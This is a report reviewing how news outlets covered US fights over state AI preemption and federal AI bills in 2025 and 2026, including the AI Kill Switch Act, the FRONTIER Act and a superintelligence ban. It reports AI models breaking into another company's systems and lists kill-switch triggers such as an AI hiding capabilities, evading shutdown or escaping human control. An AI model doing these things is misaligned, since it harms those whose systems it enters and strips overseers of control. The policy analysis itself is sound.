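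Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) described these steps accurately and quoted two critics and three supporters. One critic, Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said Trump could work with both parties in Congress to pass a federal standard if he wanted to deal with contradictory state laws. But the story opens by saying that Trump signed an order "to federally preempt" state AI regulations, which an executive order of this kind can't do by itself. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a law firm summary, says more clearly that the order "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law." A state official who read only the story's first paragraph might have thought that the state's AI laws no longer applied. The story also doesn't mention that Congress had declined to pass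 a moratorium twice that year, which probably explains why the president turned to an order.

### The White House framework and the bill against it

The recommendations came on March 20, 2026, as a four-page legislative framework covering seven areas for congressional action, including preemption. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, states would keep some authority over generally applicable laws, the siting of infrastructure and their own use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits, and that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom it.

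Nextgov/FCW covered the response in *Tech Bills of the Week*. The first item was a bill by Beyer, Matsui, Ted Lieu and two other House Democrats that, in the site's words, "explicitly prohibits any federal preemptive action" on state AI laws. Sen. Brian Schatz filed a companion bill. Nextgov/FCW did not explain how such a prohibition could last. A statute can restrain the president and federal agencies, but a later Congress can repeal or override it. With Republicans controlling both chambers and the White House, the bill was mainly a statement of the Democrats' position, and the item did not mention its chances of passing.

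The same edition described a draft by Blackburn for a single national AI rulebook. Nextgov/FCW wrote that it "mirrors" the White House framework, but the details it reported suggest otherwise. Her draft would give developers a duty to prevent harm to users and would rule out fair use as a defense for unauthorized use of copyrighted work. The White House wanted to protect developers from lawsuits and avoid requiring licenses for training data. Nextgov/FCW also did not point out that Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, was now proposing the federal law that she had said must come first.

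### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft combined preemption of state laws with federal duties for companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Under the main duties described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a federally licensed auditor to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

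In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment," according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sections on safety plans and audits would also expire after three years, so Congress would have to renew both those sections and the limit on states. The table combines DLA Piper's analysis with Roll Call's account of a document that Trahan's office released alongside the draft.

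| State law | Effect during the three years |
|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Would no longer apply |
| California's SB 942, on watermarking content | One part would no longer apply |
| Frontier safety laws in California and New York, and a similar Illinois measure | Federal duties would take their place, and state attorneys general could help enforce them |
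| Laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots | Would still apply |
| Other laws on the use or deployment of AI models | Would still apply |
| Laws of general applicability, which do not single out AI | Would still apply |

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* includes almost none of this. The headline and first paragraph both feature preemption, but the story refers only to "state regulation" in general, so a reader would probably think that the draft suspended all state AI laws. Most of the article is a thorough account of what federal agencies would do, which contractors and officials would find useful. It covers $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI standards center, a Labor Department research hub, and eight National Science Foundation centers for AI education. It omits the fines and the revenue threshold, which a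 company would need to know to work out whether the draft applied to it and what a violation might cost.

Critics mainly objected to what states would lose. Carson said in a statement that the draft would turn a floor for state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling", a line that both Nextgov/FCW and Roll Call quoted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

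The sponsors argued in an op-ed that AI's risks cross state lines and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Trahan's office said the state frontier laws would be "federalized", although Roll Call noted that the bill text doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. This reply has some merit for those laws, because the draft borrowed heavily from them and would extend similar duties nationwide, but it doesn't answer Carson's objection that states could not respond to new dangers during the three years. The definition of development could also lead to disputes. If a state required a chatbot company to test for risks to children before release, the company might argue that the law regulated development, while the state might call the requirement a condition of deployment.

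Nextgov/FCW reported that the House Democrats' AI commission refused to support the draft, which was the most important political reaction. It quoted the commission's complaint that the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment", but did not explain what the members wanted changed. Two of the commission's three chairs, Lieu and Valerie Foushee, had bills in the draft, according to DLA Piper's list, including Foushee's Expanding AI Voices Act, which Nextgov/FCW had covered in January. They still opposed the package, which suggests that their objections were strong. On the other side, the industry group NetChoice disliked the "aggressive auditing regime", and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

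### Preemption in December 2026

By December 2026, Congress had passed no general law overriding state AI laws. States had continued to legislate, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against.

The administration has kept looking for other ways to override state AI laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on the Justice Department's and Elon Musk's company xAI's lawsuits against the original, according to Broadband Breakfast's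 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

In Congress, the argument has moved to the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the June draft. On November 19, with Democrats about to take control of the House in January, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. This would largely meet Carson's objection, but it would not provide much of the uniformity that supporters of the 2025 moratorium wanted, since companies could still face stricter rules in California than elsewhere.

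## Bills on advanced AI and on agencies' use of it, 2025 to 2026

During the fight over state laws, members of Congress kept introducing bills on how federal agencies use AI. This is the subject most relevant to Nextgov/FCW's readers, and in 2026 the site covered many of these bills in *Tech Bills of the Week*.

### Agencies' own use of AI

Sen. Ed Markey and Rep. Summer Lee, both Democrats, proposed the civil rights offices covered in the first edition. The offices would deal with bias in algorithms, report to Congress and recommend policies. Nextgov/FCW contrasted the bill with White House policy. President Trump had told agencies in July 2025 to stop using "woke AI", and in December his administration told them to make sure their tools did not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas." Many agencies already have civil rights offices, and Nextgov/FCW did not explain in this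 item what the bill would change there. It also did not mention that a bill from Democrats alone had little chance in a Republican Congress.

A second bill in that edition, from Rep. Bennie Thompson, would bar Immigration and Customs Enforcement from using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app, anywhere except ports of entry. It would also require the government to destroy the biometric data within 12 hours of collecting it.

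Nextgov/FCW reported that Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill on the Pentagon dealt with AI in domestic surveillance, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, but did not say what the department could or could not do in each case. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that a similar bill by Sen. Elissa Slotkin would bar the department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Arms control experts welcomed the Democrats' proposals, but some thought their workarounds could make them "toothless", according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*.

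Nextgov/FCW reported that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the annual defense bill. This was a much better route than a separate bill from a senator in the minority, because the defense bill reliably passes. NOTUS reported that the defense bill might also include a ban on autonomous systems killing without human authorization.

Two other military bills proposed less dramatic changes. Sen. Mark Kelly's bill, which went to the Armed Services Committee, would have the defense secretary study how AI affects troops' effectiveness, skills and readiness. Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed planned a framework for how the Pentagon buys and tests AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Theirs was probably the military bill most worth following for contractors.

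In April 2026, Sen. Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would require law enforcement agencies to report how they use AI with "unminimized" information from Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) investigations. Information is unminimized if officials have not yet removed or masked details about Americans. Section 702 of FISA lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and they also collect some Americans' messages in the process. Nextgov/FCW quoted the term "unminimized" without explaining it, which makes the bill hard to understand. It also reported that the bill had gone to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

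Section 702 lapsed on June 12 because Congress could not agree on renewing it. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that surveillance would probably continue through March 2027 under existing certifications, so a reporting requirement could still have some effect. Lawmakers returned to the subject later in the year, when a Nextgov/FCW roundup included "Monitoring AI's use under Section 702" in its headline.

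Rep. Sara Jacobs's Sectoral AI Governance Act seems to ask agencies to write rules, under laws they already enforce, for companies that use algorithms to decide on loans, jobs and health coverage. Jacobs's statement, quoted by Nextgov/FCW, is about those companies. But in the same item, Nextgov/FCW wrote that the bill would start rulemaking on how algorithms make decisions "within a given agency", which could easily mislead an official because it sounds like a rule for the government's own systems.

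Most of these items describe only a bill's introduction, but one bill got further. On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill to write the Commerce Department's AI standards center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The July incident and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nextgov/FCW had already covered the dangers of frontier models, including a bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require developers to report safety incidents. But its roundup headlines that summer were more often about chatbots and children, biological data or the job market.

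Nextgov/FCW's coverage changed gradually after the incident. Its reporters wrote separate stories about bills responding to it, but the August roundups still led with subjects like rental prices and environmental reviews. At the start of September, a roundup led with a proposed ban on superintelligence. Days later, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the race to build it, and over the month companies disclosed more break-ins by their models. A later roundup's headline featured a new AI agency and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

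Moran and Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) draws on the bill's text and gives the fullest account of how it would work. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

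The secretary of homeland security would decide when to order a shutdown or a slowdown, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. Possible grounds include:

- an AI system hiding its capabilities or trying to evade a shutdown order
- conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- humans losing control of the system

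Accounts differ on whether the maximum penalty of $20 million applies to each violation or each day. Politico reported it as a daily maximum, under which a company that ignored an order for weeks could owe far more.

Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* omits the penalty and the size thresholds. It also says that all three officials could order a shutdown, while Politico says only one could. A company would need to know whose order to obey. Unlike Politico, Nextgov/FCW reports that companies would have to preserve forensic records and that the government would need a graduated set of responses. The story's first sentence attributes the attack to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, though the story later correctly attributes it to a combination of models under internal testing.

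Lieu argued that AI was moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions, and that powerful systems could resist human intervention. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said no advanced model should operate without a reliable off switch. Moran expected AI to keep advancing and wanted people to remain able to control it.

The Nextgov/FCW story quotes no critics. The bill was cause for concern because it would give one cabinet secretary power over products also used in other countries. Politico reported that foreign governments were already wary of Washington's control over American models, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

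The story's main original contribution is a statement to the site from Rep. Lori Trahan, who called the incident a preview of the "catastrophic risk" from AI without federal standards and said the administration was "waking up to that reality." The statement was partly advocacy, since Trahan had her own bill to promote. Her view of the administration had some basis at the time, because the White House had recently restricted new OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it looked much less convincing in September, when Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

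### The FRONTIER Act and containment

Trahan and Obernolte introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Baeza Garcia (2026) explained in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill came out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and relies mainly on transparency reports and audits. Developers would produce model cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. They would also need a plan for managing risks, independent audits, ongoing assessments and a way to report serious safety incidents. The requirements would depend on the developer's size.

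In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors gave several reasons for this approach. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that tying the rules to heavy spending on AI research would spare startups. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that week's incident was something that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Apart from criticism of the bill's effect on state laws, the most specific criticism came from one of its sponsors, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, who called it "not perfect."

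A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted to add explicit guidelines on containment to the bill. Containment means keeping a model inside a closed environment while its developer tests it. Subramanyam said the bill "assumed" that companies would do a lot on containment, with third parties checking. He was still looking for advice on how to write the guidelines.

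The bill already called for independent evaluation of models during both training and deployment. Explicit guidelines would give evaluators something definite to check, and would address what went wrong in July more directly than a general duty to manage risk. But they could go out of date quickly if Congress wrote technical details into the law. The story does not discuss this problem. It quotes Ian Reynolds, who manages AI policy at Hugging Face and wanted standardized disclosure so that others could learn from such incidents.

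This was useful reporting on a bill that other outlets had mostly covered when it was introduced. The same story on a sister site, Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, gives both Monday and Thursday as the day of the event where Subramanyam spoke. More seriously, the story reports Subramanyam's hope for a September markup without saying whether any committee leader had agreed to hold one. By mid-September, Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the election.

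### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On September 3, Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a much stricter bill, which he wrote with Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

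The first test is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It might cover models that companies already sell, depending on how regulators read "a broad range".

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who tried to get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which the summary compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being built elsewhere.

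Sanders bases his case partly on AI companies' admissions that they may not be able to control what they build. If the companies are right, a rule that waits for harm could come too late. Trump argued against strong AI regulation in general, writing that it would bankrupt the industry and that China would not hold its companies back. The bill's international provisions address the point about China, but they depend on other governments agreeing.

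Nextgov/FCW opened a September roundup with the bill and called it "sweeping". The roundup's summary correctly distinguished the bill's ban on superintelligence from its temporary pause on other advanced AI.

### The blocked Senate attempts

On September 16, Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a different kill switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a bill quickly unless any senator objects. Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it, so it avoided the main worry about Lieu and Moran's version.

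Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to the bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported his concern that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. Narrower definitions, such as the revenue and computing power thresholds in Lieu and Moran's bill, might have addressed Paul's concern.

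At the end of the month, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Warner promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). One objection was enough to stop each bill, so the defeats don't show how many senators opposed them.

Other outlets gave readers a much better idea that September of the bills' chances of passing. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described new cooperation between the parties, including a push by Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a vote on a federal program to assess AI systems. The Axios story also listed the obstacles: the 60 votes most Senate bills need, Johnson's refusal to act before the recess and Trump's opposition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*,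 reported that senators expected none of the Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley bills to advance.

Kennedy told Semafor's Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

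Nextgov/FCW's full stories on the AI Kill Switch Act and the containment proposal have no comparable assessment. The summary of one autumn roundup did at least mention the largest obstacle, Trump's "pushback against new measures".

On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the accord as part of a White House preference for self-policing over new regulation. Its audits overlap with those in the FRONTIER Act, but a law could also bind companies that had not signed. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley called for new rules and promoted a coming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability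 for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November and will take control of both chambers in January 2027. None of the three bills on frontier models had become law by early December. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress under friendlier leaders, but a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

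Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, cited an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This is limited evidence of support for regulating frontier models, because the question combined AI with data centers, and a CBS poll found that substantial majorities opposed having a data center built in their own community.

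Two days after the election, Dille (2026) reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed coalition, was asking the new majority for federal safety standards. The coalition also hoped for more attention to consumer protection and access to the benefits of technology. A week or so later, Semafor reported on a dispute among House Democrats over which committees would handle AI, which was more relevant to the actual prospects for legislation.

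Technology bills made little progress in the weeks after the election. Democrats stayed away from a Senate Commerce Committee markup on November 18, leaving the fate of several bipartisan cybersecurity bills uncertain, according to CyberScoop's *Senate Republicans advance FCC nominee, slate of cyber bills* (2026). Members of both parties were also trying to amend the defense bill to tighten controls on AI chip exports. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released records showing that the Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped as of May.

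Investigations may come sooner than laws, since a committee can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. Incoming chairs promised to examine AI companies, chips and data centers, among other subjects (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The administration will have its own findings by then, because a task force that Trump created in October was due to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

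Democrats had not settled who would write the next AI bills. Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, declined to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer, who hosted the 2023 forums, has not said where he stands.
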